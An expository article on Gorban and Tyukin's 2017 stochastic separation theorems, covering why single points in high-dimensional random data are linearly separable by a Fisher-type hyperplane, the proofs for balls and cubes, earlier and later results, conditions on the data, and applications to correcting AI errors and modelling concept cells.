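# Gorban and Tyukin's stochastic separation theorems (2017)

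## What do the theorems say, and what was new about them?

In *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban and Tyukin (2017) proved that in a space with many dimensions, a single flat boundary can very probably separate any one point of a random set from all the others, even if the set is enormous. A short formula gives the position of the boundary. For 2.7 million points chosen uniformly at random from a 100-dimensional ball, the probability that every point can be separated in this way is at least 99%.

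An engineering problem motivated the theorems. A trained AI system, such as a program that finds pedestrians in images, occasionally makes a mistake. Retraining it takes computing power, time and often the original training data, and may damage what the system already does well. Gorban and Tyukin wanted a correction that works immediately, needs only one example of the mistake, and leaves the other answers unchanged. Suppose that n numbers describe the system's state each time it handles an image. Each state is then a point in n dimensions, and the mistake is one point among many that represent correct answers. If a flat boundary separates that point from the others, a simple add-on can recognise the state and override the system's answer.

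Alexander Gorban held a chair in applied mathematics at the University of Leicester from 2004 and had worked on statistical physics, chemical kinetics and neural networks. He died in September 2025. Ivan Tyukin was his colleague in the Leicester mathematics department. Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, partly funded the work through grants for partnerships between universities and firms. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016), a companion paper on the engineering side by Gorban, Burton and colleagues, had co-authors at the chip designer ARM and at Spectral Edge, a Cambridge company. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) mentions later tests on video streams and security tasks with ARM and two other firms, Apical and VMS.

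### Points, boundaries and corners

Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, three specify a point in a room, and n specify a point in n-dimensional space. The same formulas for distance and angle work there, even though nobody can picture such a space when n is large.

A *linear functional* is a weighted sum of a point's coordinates, such as 3x + 4y for a point on the sheet of paper. The points where this sum equals some threshold, say 20, form a straight line, with higher sums on one side and lower sums on the other. In a room, such points form a flat plane, and in n dimensions they form a flat boundary called a *hyperplane*. A point is *linearly separable* from a set if some hyperplane has the point on one side and the whole set on the other. Gorban and Tyukin call a set linearly separable if each of its points is linearly separable from the rest, possibly by a different hyperplane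 for each point.

Now hammer some nails into a board and stretch a rubber band around them all. The band encloses the *convex hull* of the nails, and the nails at which the band bends are the corners, or *extreme points*, of the hull. In three dimensions, tight plastic film does the job of the rubber band. For a finite set, a point is linearly separable from the others exactly when it is a corner of the hull. One direction is easy to check. A nail that is not a corner is a weighted average of other nails, so its value under any linear functional is the same average of their values, and an average cannot exceed every number that goes into it. The other direction is a classical theorem about convex sets. (Infinite sets can misbehave. On the outline of a running track, the spot where a straight meets a bend is an extreme point, yet any line that touches the track there contains the whole straight.)

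If a thousand nails are scattered evenly over a disc, a rubber band stretched around them touches only a few dozen, so most nails are not corners. The reverse is true in high dimensions, and small sets already hint at this. Three points in the plane form a triangle, four points in space form a tetrahedron, and n + 1 points in n dimensions form a simplex, where every point is a corner. If the edges have bounded length, the volume of a simplex shrinks at least as fast as 1/n! as n grows. One more random point therefore almost never lands inside it, provided the distribution is reasonably regular. Because the volume shrinks so fast, Gorban and Tyukin expected that much larger random sets would also consist of corners.

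### The main claim

Draw M points i.i.d., that is, independently of one another and from the same probability distribution. Choose a permitted probability of failure ϑ, such as 0.01. The claim is that there are positive numbers a and b such that, whenever

M < a·exp(bn),

every point of the set is linearly separable from the rest with probability greater than 1 − ϑ. The values of a and b depend on the distribution and on ϑ. The probability refers to the draw of the whole set: with ϑ = 0.01, at most about one set in a hundred would contain even a single point that no hyperplane isolates. Because the bound is exponential in n, a fixed number of extra dimensions multiplies the permitted size of the set by a fixed factor.

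The 2017 paper proves this for two kinds of distribution. In the first, the points are uniformly distributed in a ball. In the second, they follow a *product distribution* in a cube, meaning that each point's coordinates are independent random variables.

The formula for the boundary matters to an engineer as much as the fact that a boundary exists. To cut off a point x, subtract the average of the data from x and use the n numbers that result as the weights. The boundary is then perpendicular to the line from the centre of the data to x. This is a version of the discriminant that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, a linear classifier that a user computes directly from means and covariances, with no iterative training. (For data with unequal spread in different directions, a change of coordinates called whitening comes first.)

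The recipe does not work for every corner point. For example, the four points (3, 4), (5, 4), (4, 1) and (−12, −9) have the origin as their average. To isolate (3, 4), the recipe uses the weights 3 and 4. That point then scores 25, but (5, 4) scores 31, so the prescribed line fails. The weights −1 and 2 would have worked, because they give (3, 4) a score of 5 and the other three points 3, −2 and −6. Finding such weights in general means solving an optimisation problem. According to the theorems, this search is usually unnecessary in high dimensions because the prescribed boundary already separates the point.

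### One point against the rest, or any group against the rest

The claim has two versions, which are easily confused: that one random point is separable from all the others, or that every point in the set is. The second is harder to satisfy, and the largest set it permits is roughly the square root of the size permitted by the first. For a ball in 50 dimensions, Gorban and colleagues calculated that one random point is separable from a billion others with probability of about 0.996. Their example of the second version has only 1,000 points, which are all separable from one another with probability above 0.985.

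Both versions concern separating one point at a time from the rest of the set. They don't guarantee that a hyperplane can divide the set into any two groups the user chooses, which is generally impossible for large sets. This limit follows from the function counting theorem, usually attributed to the information theorist Thomas Cover and dated 1965. Cover (1964) had already included the theorem in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, crediting several earlier authors whose proofs all follow one by the geometer Schläfli.

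Give each of M points one of two labels. There are 2^M ways to do so, and the theorem counts the ways for which a hyperplane puts the two labels on opposite sides. If the hyperplane has d adjustable weights and the points are in general position (no accidental alignments), the count is

C(M, d) = 2·[B(M−1, 0) + B(M−1, 1) + … + B(M−1, d−1)],

where B(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the short proof. Add a new point to M old ones that already have separable labels. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a slight nudge puts the point on either side, and the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point uses up one weight, so C(M+1, d) = C(M, d) + C(M, d−1), and repeating the step gives the formula.

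At M = 2d, exactly half of all labellings are separable. For large d, the share drops from nearly all to nearly none as M crosses a narrow range around 2d. Cover's count is for hyperplanes through the origin. A hyperplane with a free threshold in n dimensions has n + 1 weights, so half of all labellings are separable at 2(n + 1) points, or 202 points in 100 dimensions. With 300 points in 100 dimensions, the chance that random labels are separable is below one in ten million.

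Hyperplanes cannot realise every labelling of 300 points in 100 dimensions, but the separation theorems can still hold for 2.7 million points because they require only the labellings that single out one point. With 2.7 million points, hyperplanes can realise about 10^485 of the roughly 10^812,781 possible labellings. That is a tiny fraction, but it is far more than the 2.7 million labellings the theorems require.

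Cover's theorem counts the separable labellings but does not show whether they include those that set a single point against the rest. Four points in the plane, no three on a line, always have 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings are those that pair up opposite corners, and each single point can be separated from the rest. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the two inseparable labellings are those that give the inner point one label and the other three points the other. Because the count is the same in both cases, showing that high dimensions favour the arrangement without inner points requires a further argument about where random points tend to lie.

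### What was known before 2017

Mathematicians had such arguments well before Gorban and Tyukin. In *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020) name two precursors, Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988) and Donoho and Tanner's *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009). According to their summary of the earlier result, all M random points are corners of their convex hull with probability above 1 − ϑ once n exceeds B·ln M, where B depends only on ϑ. This condition is equivalent to M < exp(n/B), so the bound on M grows exponentially with n, as in the main claim.

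Donoho and Tanner describe the effect for points from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. They let the number of points grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, far slower than exponentially, but reach a stronger conclusion. The segment between a typical pair of points runs along the surface of the hull instead of through its interior, and a typical group of k points spans a face of the hull as long as k stays below a threshold that they compute. Slightly shifting a hyperplane that touches the hull along such a face separates the whole group from the other points. Small typical groups can therefore be separable even where random half-and-half labels are not. Donoho and Tanner also solved nearly three million optimisation problems with several kinds of non-Gaussian random matrices and found the thresholds in almost the same places, which was early evidence suggesting that this geometry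 does not depend on the normal distribution.

Earlier work also covered the cube. Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid studied how many random points it takes for their convex hull to fill an n-dimensional cube. *Threshold for the expected measure of the convex hull of random points* (2023) restates their result that, for uniformly distributed points, the threshold is about exp(κn) points, where κ is given by an integral and is about 0.76. With noticeably fewer points, the hull takes up a vanishing share of the cube as n grows. A new uniform point then almost certainly falls outside the hull, so some hyperplane separates it from all the others. This work therefore already implied the one-point version of the claim for uniform points in a cube, but not the formula for the hyperplane.

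The closest earlier result came from Gorban and colleagues, who proved in 2016 that both versions of the claim hold for points spread evenly in a ball or an ellipsoid, using the same perpendicular hyperplane. For the cube and the normal distribution they had only numerical demonstrations, and they conjectured from these that the property holds for all sufficiently regular high-dimensional distributions. The same line of work in 2016 included a result on pairs of linear functionals, in which a second hyperplane at right angles to the first excludes the few points that the first does not. This raises the permitted number of points further, and a version of the result became the third theorem of the 2017 paper.

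Gorban and Tyukin called the properties they had found "surprising and, as far as we are concerned, new", and their reference list contains neither Bárány and Füredi nor Donoho and Tanner. Bare separability in the ball was not new. The claim to novelty is more justified for the explicit boundary, and Gorban and Tyukin later placed it there themselves. Writing with Grechuk and others, they called separation by the Fisher discriminant a strengthening of the older statements that random points are extreme. If a point is a corner of the convex hull, some hyperplane separates it from the rest, and the later result specifies one that a machine can compute in one step.

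The 2017 paper added two things to Gorban and Tyukin's earlier work. It replaced estimates for the ball that required a search for the best value of an auxiliary parameter with short inequalities that give a permitted M directly from n and ϑ. It also supplied a proof for product distributions in the cube, where the 2016 work had offered simulations. The coordinates must be independent, and each must stay between 0 and 1 with a variance above some fixed positive level, but they need not all follow the same distribution. Recorded data often have bounded ranges, so this case is closer to practice than a uniform distribution in a ball, although independence between attributes is a strong assumption for real measurements.

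## Why is a random point so easy to separate in high dimensions?

A random point in a high-dimensional ball almost always lies close to the surface. Nearly all other random points, when projected onto the line from the centre to that point, land close to the centre, so a hyperplane fits easily between the point and the rest. Both facts are examples of *concentration of measure*, the tendency of random points in many dimensions to gather in thin layers.

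### Where the volume of a ball lies

Scaling a figure by a factor r multiplies its area by r², its volume by r³ and its n-dimensional volume by r^n. If r is less than 1, a ball of radius 1 therefore has a fraction r^n of its volume within distance r of the centre and the remaining 1 − r^n in the shell outside. With r = 0.9, the shell holds 19% of a disc, 27% of a three-dimensional ball and 99.997% of a ball in 100 dimensions.

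A hyperplane perpendicular to any chosen direction, at distance r from the centre, cuts off a piece of the ball called a *spherical cap*. The cap's share of the ball's volume is at most half of ρ^n, where ρ = √(1 − r²), because the cap fits into half of a ball of radius ρ. This smaller ball is centred at O′, the point where the hyperplane meets the axis, which is the line through the original centre in the chosen direction. A point of the cap at height h above the original centre and distance s from the axis satisfies h² + s² ≤ 1 and h ≥ r, so its squared distance from O′ is (h − r)² + s² ≤ 1 + r² − 2hr ≤ 1 − r². For r = 1/√2, or about 0.71, the bound is 25% of the area of a disc but only 4.4 × 10^−16 of the volume of a ball in 100 dimensions.

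Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near the equator perpendicular to any given direction. In a ball of radius 1, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to at most 1. Their average is therefore at most 1/n, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions. A typical point is far from the centre because it has many small coordinates, and it is unlikely to lie far out in a direction chosen beforehand. In 100 dimensions, a hyperplane at distance 0.71 from the centre is about seven times farther out than a typical coordinate.

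Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, trace these ideas to the physics of gases. If a point is chosen at random on the unit sphere in n dimensions, each of its coordinates is nearly normally distributed with variance 1/n when n is large. Maxwell used this fact to get the distribution of one velocity component in a gas. Paul Lévy extended it from coordinates to any function on the sphere that does not change too steeply.

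Concentration also makes random directions nearly perpendicular to one another. In 100 dimensions, the angle between two random directions lies between 60 and 120 degrees with probability above 99.999%. At most 1,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, but an inequality that Gorban and Tyukin give implies that, with 99% probability, every pair among about 2,200 random directions will be within 12 degrees of perpendicular. Concentration also makes the distances from a given point to random points almost equal, so searching a database for the most similar item becomes difficult or even useless.

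### Separating points in a ball

One way to separate a point x from M − 1 other random points in the n-dimensional unit ball is to use a hyperplane perpendicular to the line from the centre to x, at distance r from the centre. This works if x is more than r from the centre and no other point lies in the cap beyond the hyperplane. The first condition fails with probability r^n. Each of the other points falls in the cap with probability at most 0.5ρ^n, where ρ = √(1 − r²). The cap's position depends on x, but this bound still holds because the other points are independent of x.

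The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the failures are related. The hyperplane therefore separates x with probability at least

1 − r^n − 0.5(M − 1)ρ^n.

For every point to have its own separating hyperplane, all M points must lie in the shell, and no point may lie in the cap of any other. There are M(M − 1) ways to violate the second condition, so the probability of success is at least

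1 − M·r^n − 0.5M(M − 1)ρ^n.

These two inequalities are the core of Gorban and Tyukin's first theorem. The number of possible failures grows only as M or M², while the probability of each one shrinks exponentially with n. M can therefore grow exponentially with n before the sum of these probabilities reaches the permitted ϑ. A third inequality, with the last term doubled, bounds the angle between any two points, measured from the centre, so that its cosine is below r. This version suits data scaled to equal length, and it also gives a margin of separation.

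In the 2017 example, n = 100, ϑ = 0.01 and r = 1/√2. Then r^n and ρ^n both equal 2^−50, and one point is separable from about 2.25 × 10^13 others. To get a short formula for the version with all points, Gorban and Tyukin replaced M·r^n with the larger quantity M²·r^n. This gives the condition

M² < ϑ / (r^n + 0.5ρ^n),

for which r = 1/√2 is almost the best choice. The right-hand side is about 7.5 × 10^12, and its square root is the published limit of 2,740,000 points.

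The theorem permits far more points than that. Without the simplification, r = 1/√2 gives 4.7 million points, and r² = 0.6, which is close to the best value, gives about 770 million. These two figures are not in the 2017 paper. They come from substituting the values into the inequality for all points, as do the table's other entries for 100 dimensions and ϑ = 0.01.

| r² | Probability of missing the shell, r^n | Bound on the cap, 0.5ρ^n | Largest M, one point | Largest M, all points |
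|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.9 × 10^−16 | 4.4 × 10^−16 | 2.25 × 10^13 | 4.7 million |
| 0.6 | 8.1 × 10^−12 | 6.3 × 10^−21 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 770 million |
| 0.81 | 2.7 × 10^−5 | 4.3 × 10^−37 | 2.3 × 10^34 | 376 |

Moving the hyperplane outwards makes the cap smaller but leaves more points too close to the centre. For a single point, this hardly matters until r^n approaches ϑ. For a whole set, it matters at much smaller values of r^n, because any of the M points could lie too close to the centre. The square-root relation between the two versions holds only while M·r^n stays small, and at r² = 0.81 it no longer holds at all. Grechuk and colleagues give a higher limit for all points in the same case, 1.6 × 10^14 rather than 770 million, from a sharper later theorem.

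### Adding a second neuron

An engineer correcting a particular mistake cannot choose r freely, because the mistake is a given point and the hyperplane cannot lie farther from the centre than that point does. The third theorem of the 2017 paper estimates how much a second hyperplane helps when a few other points remain in the cap.

A *neuron* here is a linear functional that fires when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. The cascade in the theorem accepts a point only if two neurons both fire. With no restriction on the weights, two neurons could isolate any point of any finite set. One would project the set onto a plane where no other point lands on the chosen one, then enclose that point between two lines that meet at a very acute angle. In the companion paper, Gorban and colleagues rejected this solution as fragile because the two neurons' weights would be almost exact opposites, and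 a small change in either could destroy the separation. They instead required the two weight vectors to be perpendicular.

The second neuron's weight vector is orthogonal to the first's, so it separates points in the remaining n − 1 dimensions. If the cap contains up to n − 1 unwanted points, then together with x there are at most n points in n − 1 dimensions. Barring accidental alignments, these are corners of a simplex, so a hyperplane can separate x from the others. The cascade therefore succeeds if x lies in the shell and its cap contains at most n − 1 other points, whereas a single neuron requires the cap to contain no other points.

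In the example with 100 dimensions and r = 1/√2, this raises the permitted M for one point to about 7 × 10^16, about 3,000 times the limit for a single neuron. At this M, the cap contains at most about 31 other points on average, and the second neuron can remove 99. The probability that the cap contains more than 99 is below 5 × 10^−9, far less than the permitted 1%, so M could be more than twice as large. For a fixed r, however, the second neuron doesn't change the exponential rate at which M can grow with n, because this rate still depends on the size of the cap.

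### Independent coordinates in a cube

The argument for the ball relies on ratios of volumes, so it doesn't help when the points follow some other distribution. For product distributions in a cube, Gorban and Tyukin used Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality. It concerns the average of n independent quantities, each between 0 and 1. The probability that this average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), and the same bound holds for falling short by t or more.

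The squared distance from a random point to the mean of the distribution is a sum of n such quantities, one for each coordinate. Its expected value, R₀², is the sum of the coordinates' variances, so it is at least nσ₀² if each variance is at least σ₀². Hoeffding's inequality with t = 0.5R₀²/n then shows that the squared distance lies between 0.5R₀² and 1.5R₀², except with probability at most 2·exp(−0.5nσ₀⁴). The points again lie in a shell, but here they gather around its middle, at distance R₀ from the mean, rather than at its outer edge.

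The hyperplane for x is perpendicular to the line from the mean to x and touches the inner surface of the shell at a point O′. By the same calculation as for the cap, any point of the shell beyond the hyperplane lies within distance R₀ of O′. Random points rarely come that close. Their expected squared distance from O′ is 1.5R₀², of which R₀² comes from their own scatter around the mean and 0.5R₀² from the distance between the mean and O′. For a point to lie within R₀ of O′, its squared distance must be at least 0.5R₀² below the expected value. O′ lies on the segment from the mean to x and therefore inside the cube, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again and the probability is at most exp(−0.5nσ₀⁴).

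Adding up the failures for all M points gives the second theorem. One point is separable from the rest with probability at least

1 − 3M·exp(−0.5nσ₀⁴),

and for the version with all points, M(M + 1) replaces 3M. The limits of 0.5 and 1.5 are a choice. The theorem allows other widths for the shell, but this one makes the two kinds of failure shrink at the same rate.

The growth is exponential but very slow. A coordinate distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so the exponential term is exp(−n/288). For M = 20,000, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of separating one point only when n is at least about 4,500, and it guarantees nothing below about n = 3,170. The version for all points needs about 7,030 dimensions. Grechuk and colleagues later called the cube bound impractical for dimensions in the hundreds. Even with the largest possible variance, where each coordinate is 0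 or 1 with equal probability, the theorem allows only 141 points in 500 dimensions.

The bound is weak partly because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the limits 0 and 1, so it must also cover quantities that jump between them with a standard deviation of 0.5. The squared deviation of a uniform coordinate from its mean has a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so the shell is much thinner than the bound implies. Gorban and Tyukin described the estimates as far from optimal and considered the exponential dependence on n their main message.

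### Simulated points

Simulations show separation in far fewer dimensions. For the 2017 paper, Gorban and Tyukin drew 100 samples of 20,000 points each. They concluded from numerical experiments that, for practical purposes, the uniform distribution in a cube is no worse than that in a ball.

In the companion paper, Gorban and colleagues drew 10,000 points at a time, either uniformly from a cube or from a normal distribution. They placed a hyperplane through each point, perpendicular to the line from the centre to that point, then counted the points for which all the others lay on the same side as the centre. They repeated this 50 times for each number of dimensions. The table shows the median share of separable points, next to the lower bound they calculated for the ball.

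| n | Ball, calculated lower bound | Cube, median | Normal distribution, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.946 | 0.947 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

In the cube, 30 dimensions are enough to separate 99.9% of the points. The second theorem guarantees even a 99% probability of separating one point among 10,000 only from about 4,300 dimensions. The figures support the comparison between cube and ball from 20 dimensions up, but at 5 and 10 dimensions the cube's medians are below the lower bound for the ball.

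The shares in the table apply to the claim about a single point, so a share of 0.999 does not mean that every point in the set can be separated from the rest. At n = 30, the prescribed hyperplane still failed for about eight of the 10,000 points in the median cube sample and about 180 in the median normal sample. A different hyperplane may separate some of these points, so the simulations give a lower bound on the share of linearly separable points.

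Normal points are harder to separate than points in the cube, probably because their shell is thicker. In 20 dimensions, the squared distance from the centre has a standard deviation of 32% of its mean for normal points, compared with 20% for points in the cube. More of the normal points therefore lie well inside the shell. A hyperplane through such a point cuts off a larger part of the distribution, so other points are more likely to lie beyond it.

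## What must the data be like for the theorems to hold?

Real data rarely match either of the distributions in the 2017 proofs. Gorban and Tyukin expected all "essentially high-dimensional" distributions to behave like the ball, but could not yet specify which distributions those were. Later papers identified two conditions. Points far from the centre must be very rare (no heavy tails), and no region of small volume may hold much of the probability. The precise form of these conditions varies between theorems, and the permitted number of points M depends strongly on it.

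### The excluded ball

Call a point x *Fisher-separable* from another point y if the prescribed hyperplane, perpendicular to the line from the data centre to x, cuts x off from y. Take the centre as the origin and write x·y for the sum of the products of their coordinates. The hyperplane fails when x·y ≥ x·x. Completing the square turns this into

|x − y/2| ≤ |y|/2,

where the bars denote length. So x fails to be Fisher-separable from y exactly when x lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the centre to y. In the earlier example of four points in the plane, (3, 4) lies inside the circle whose diameter runs from the origin to (5, 4), which is why the recipe could not isolate it.

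A point x is separable from a whole set only if it lies outside the excluded ball of every other point, and both conditions on the data follow from this. A point y far from the centre has a large excluded ball, which can cover much of the data, so distant points must be rare. Even a small excluded ball is a problem if it contains a large share of the probability, so the probability must not be too concentrated in small regions.

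If all points lie in a ball of radius 1, an excluded ball has a radius of at most 1/2 and fills at most 2^−n of the volume. For uniformly distributed points, x falls into the excluded ball of a given y with probability (|y|/2)^n. The average of |y|^n over the ball is 1/2, so the probability for two random points is 2^−(n+1). Since M points form M(M − 1) ordered pairs, the expected number of failures is M(M − 1)·2^−(n+1). In 100 dimensions, this number stays below 0.01 up to about 1.6 × 10^14 points, compared with 2.7 million in the 2017 paper. The 2017 proof put all the hyperplanes at one common distance from the centre and required every point to lie farther out, whereas counting pairs lets each hyperplane pass through its own point.

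For points drawn uniformly from a ball, searching for better hyperplanes could add little to this. According to *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, Bárány and Füredi showed that all M points are corners of their convex hull with probability above 1 − c² if M is at most c·2^(n/2), and that this limit is tight up to a polynomial factor in n. The limit for the prescribed hyperplane, √(2ϑ)·2^(n/2), grows at the same exponential rate.

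### Data that are not i.i.d.

The bound on the volume of an excluded ball holds wherever y lies, so the other points need not be random at all. A 2018 theorem, which Grechuk and colleagues restate, builds on this. Let Y be any finite set in the unit ball, and draw x from a distribution on the ball whose density is always below C/r^n times the uniform density. Choose a threshold α between 1/2 and 1, and let r lie between 1/(2α) and 1. If Y has fewer than

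ϑ·(2rα)^n / C

points, then with probability above 1 − ϑ every y in Y satisfies x·y < α(x·x). With α below 1, the other points stay clear of the hyperplane by a margin. The proof takes two steps. An excluded ball now has a radius of at most 1/(2α), so x lands in it with probability at most C/(2rα)^n, and adding this up over all points of Y gives the result.

For n = 100, α = 0.8, r = 0.75, C = 1 and ϑ = 0.01, the density may exceed the uniform one by a factor of up to 3.1 × 10^12, and Y may contain up to 828,180 points. A uniform distribution over a ball of radius 0.75 already reaches this density, because such a ball occupies only 3.2 × 10^−13 of the unit ball's volume. With α = 1, r must be greater than 1/2, because at r = 1/2 the whole distribution of x could lie in the excluded ball of a single y.

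This theorem does not require the points of Y to be i.i.d. They may come from several distributions, form clusters or depend on one another. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* credits Geoffrey Hinton with the remark that real data streams are far from i.i.d. If every point of a set must be separable, the density bound must hold for each point given the positions of all the others, and the limit in the example falls from 828,180 to 910.

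The theorems still need some restriction on dependence, as an example from Grechuk and colleagues shows. Let y be a random corner of a cube, and let x be a random corner of the half-sized cube whose long diagonal runs from the centre of the large cube to y. Given y, x can still take 2^n positions, but all lie on the surface of y's excluded ball, so the prescribed hyperplane never separates x from y.

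Random noise can make up for bad structure in the data if there are enough dimensions. One of the paper's models allows arbitrary points within 1 − ε of the centre, even if they are clustered or all lie in a plane, and shifts each by a random vector drawn from a ball of radius ε. For 100,000 points and ε = 1/2, the theorem guarantees that the whole set is separable with probability 0.9998 in 1,000 dimensions. With ε = 1/10, the guaranteed probability is only 0.96 even in 20,000 dimensions. The hyperplane for each point also uses the point's unshifted position as its centre, which a user would have to know or estimate.

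### Better limits for known distributions

For independent coordinates in a cube, Grechuk and colleagues applied Hoeffding's inequality directly to x·y − x·x, which is a sum of n independent terms. With 500 dimensions, ϑ = 0.01 and a standard deviation σ₀ of 0.5 in each coordinate, this raises the 2017 limit of 141 points to about 48.5 million. The new version also needs only the average variance of the coordinates to be large enough, so a few attributes can be nearly constant.

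These formulas have to hold for every product distribution with the given variance, so the limits rise further if the distribution is known. The table gives the largest M for which all points are Fisher-separable with 99% probability. The exponential distribution in the last row has a density that depends only on the distance from the centre and falls exponentially with it.

| Distribution | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
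|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | 4.7 million | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^29 |
| Uniform in a cube | 11,578 | 1.3 × 10^9 | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| Normal | 2,075 | 14 million | 5.6 × 10^14 |
| Exponential, spherically symmetric | 249 | 203,805 | 1.1 × 10^11 |

The limits for the cube fit the earlier simulations well. For 10,000 uniform points in 30 dimensions, the formula gives an expected number of failing pairs below 84, and the median simulated sample had about eight failing points.

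### How thin the tails must be

A distribution is *log-concave* if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, one whose graph never bends upwards along any straight line. Such a density has no separate peaks, and its tails shrink at least exponentially. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on convex bodies are log-concave.

Gorban and Tyukin conjectured in 2017 that log-concave distributions have the separation property. The 2018 work confirmed this, but for whitened log-concave data its theorem lets the number of points M grow only as a·exp(b√n), where n is the dimension. Going from 100 to 400 dimensions doubles the exponent, whereas in the earlier theorems it would quadruple.

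Grechuk and colleagues prove by example that this rate cannot be improved much for the class as a whole. In their example, the coordinates are independent and each has the double-exponential density, proportional to exp(−√2·|t|). For two such points x and y, x·y − x·x is a sum of n terms with an average of −1 each, so it is usually close to −n and x is separable from y. But a single large term can cancel the rest. If the first coordinate of x lies between √n and 2√n and that of y exceeds 3√n, the first term is at least n. The probability of this shrinks only like exp(−4√2·√n), so a set much larger than exp(4√2·√n) will almost certainly contain a failing pair. For normal coordinates, the probability of a value above 3√n shrinks roughly like exp(−4.5n), so this kind of failure is exponentially rare.

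The coordinates in this example are i.i.d. and already whitened, so independence alone is not enough for exponential growth. The cube theorem of 2017 avoids the problem because its coordinates are bounded. The counterexample applies only to the prescribed hyperplane, and another hyperplane might still isolate the points.

The number of separable points again grows exponentially with the dimension n under *strong log-concavity*. This requires the logarithm of the density to curve downwards everywhere at least as much as that of some normal distribution, and this minimum curvature must not shrink as n grows. If it is 80% of the standard normal distribution's curvature, 12 million points in 200 dimensions are all separable with 99% probability. Grechuk and colleagues extended the result to mixtures of such distributions, and so to some clustered data, provided that the mean of each cluster is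 closer to the overall centre than the points of any cluster are on average.

### How many dimensions the data really have

If any separating hyperplane will do, a weaker condition on small regions is enough. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* calls it *smeared absolute continuity*. It requires convex regions with an exponentially small share of the ball's volume to have exponentially small probability, whatever the positions of the other points. Points outside the ball must be just as rare. The convex hull of a moderately exponential number of points fills such a small share of the ball that, under this condition, a further point almost never lands inside it. This result answered a question from Donoho and Tanner about which distributions have the property they had observed. Its numerical guarantee is weak, because the number of points may grow by at most 5% per dimension,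 which gives no more than 131 points in 100 dimensions.

Data with few real dimensions violate this condition. Suppose that a device records 100 attributes that are all linear functions of one temperature. The measurements lie on a straight line in 100-dimensional space, so their convex hull is a segment, and only its two end points are separable from the rest. The n in the formulas should therefore be the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of dimensions the data actually occupy, which is 1 here rather than 100.

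The theorems do not guarantee separability for data with low intrinsic dimension, but the points may still be separable. For example, points on a parabola form a one-dimensional set, but because the curve bends, each point is a vertex of their convex hull and can be separated from the others by a line.

One way to measure the relevant dimension of a data set is to count the pairs of points that cannot be separated. If a share p of all ordered pairs is inseparable, a ball with uniformly distributed points and the same share has log₂(1/p) − 1 dimensions. One inseparable pair in a million corresponds to about 19 dimensions. A similar comparison with a sphere gave 14 to 27 dimensions for a set of face photographs that had 57 coordinates after preprocessing. Such comparisons require accurate formulas because, as Grechuk and colleagues point out, an exponent wrong by a factor of two makes the estimated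 dimension wrong by the same factor.

Whitening removes only linear correlations and unequal spread, which would otherwise interfere with the simple construction of the hyperplane. The usual procedure subtracts the mean, finds the principal components, discards those with very little variance and rescales the rest to variance 1. Whitening need not be exact, as long as no remaining direction has a far smaller variance than the others.

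Whitening cannot add dimensions. The 100 temperature attributes vary in only one direction, so whitening leaves one coordinate. If the attributes also contain a little measurement noise and the user keeps all 100 directions, whitening inflates the noise until it has as much variance as the temperature in each direction. The data then look high-dimensional only because of the noise. Whitening also doesn't remove heavy tails, clusters or non-linear dependence, and it would change nothing in the double-exponential example.

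### Neurons that respond to one person

The question of real dimensions also arises when the theorems are applied to the brain. Some neurons, called *concept cells*, respond to one particular person or object, whether the subject sees a picture or reads the name. The best-known example responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, explain this selectivity with the separation theorems. In their model a neuron acts as a hyperplane, like the artificial neurons in the 2017 cascade. If many such neurons receive the same high-dimensional signal, each can pick out one item from a set that can be far larger than the number of inputs.

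This explanation requires a neuron to have many statistically independent inputs. A neuron may have thousands of connections, but if they carry variations of a few signals, it is in the same position as the device with 100 temperature readings. The theorems also explain only how a neuron can single out one point. A photograph and a written name must produce similar signals before one neuron can respond to both, and Gorban and colleagues attribute that similarity to earlier processing. They also note that neuroscientists now think a small group of cells, rather than a single one, encodes each concept.

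*Physics of Life Reviews* published the paper in 2019 with comments from other researchers. Vladik Kreinovich described the phenomena as "unheard-of simplicity", a phrase from Boris Pasternak. Grechuk and colleagues cite Věra Kůrková's comment when they call the move away from i.i.d. data an important problem for machine learning. This problem also matters for neurons, since the signals that reach a neuron are hardly an i.i.d. sample. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, whose team had published the Aniston recordings, called his comment "Akakhievitch revisited", after a fictional neurosurgeon who erased concepts by removing the matching cells.

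### Separating two classes

Many practical tasks involve two groups of points, such as images of cats and images of dogs. Zhang (2026) argues in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* that the separation theorems do not directly cover this case, because they are about isolating single points. Images of the same kind of object also tend to lie near a low-dimensional surface, because a few factors such as pose account for most of their variation. This objection is sound and agrees with the limits on arbitrary groupings that follow from Cover's theorem.

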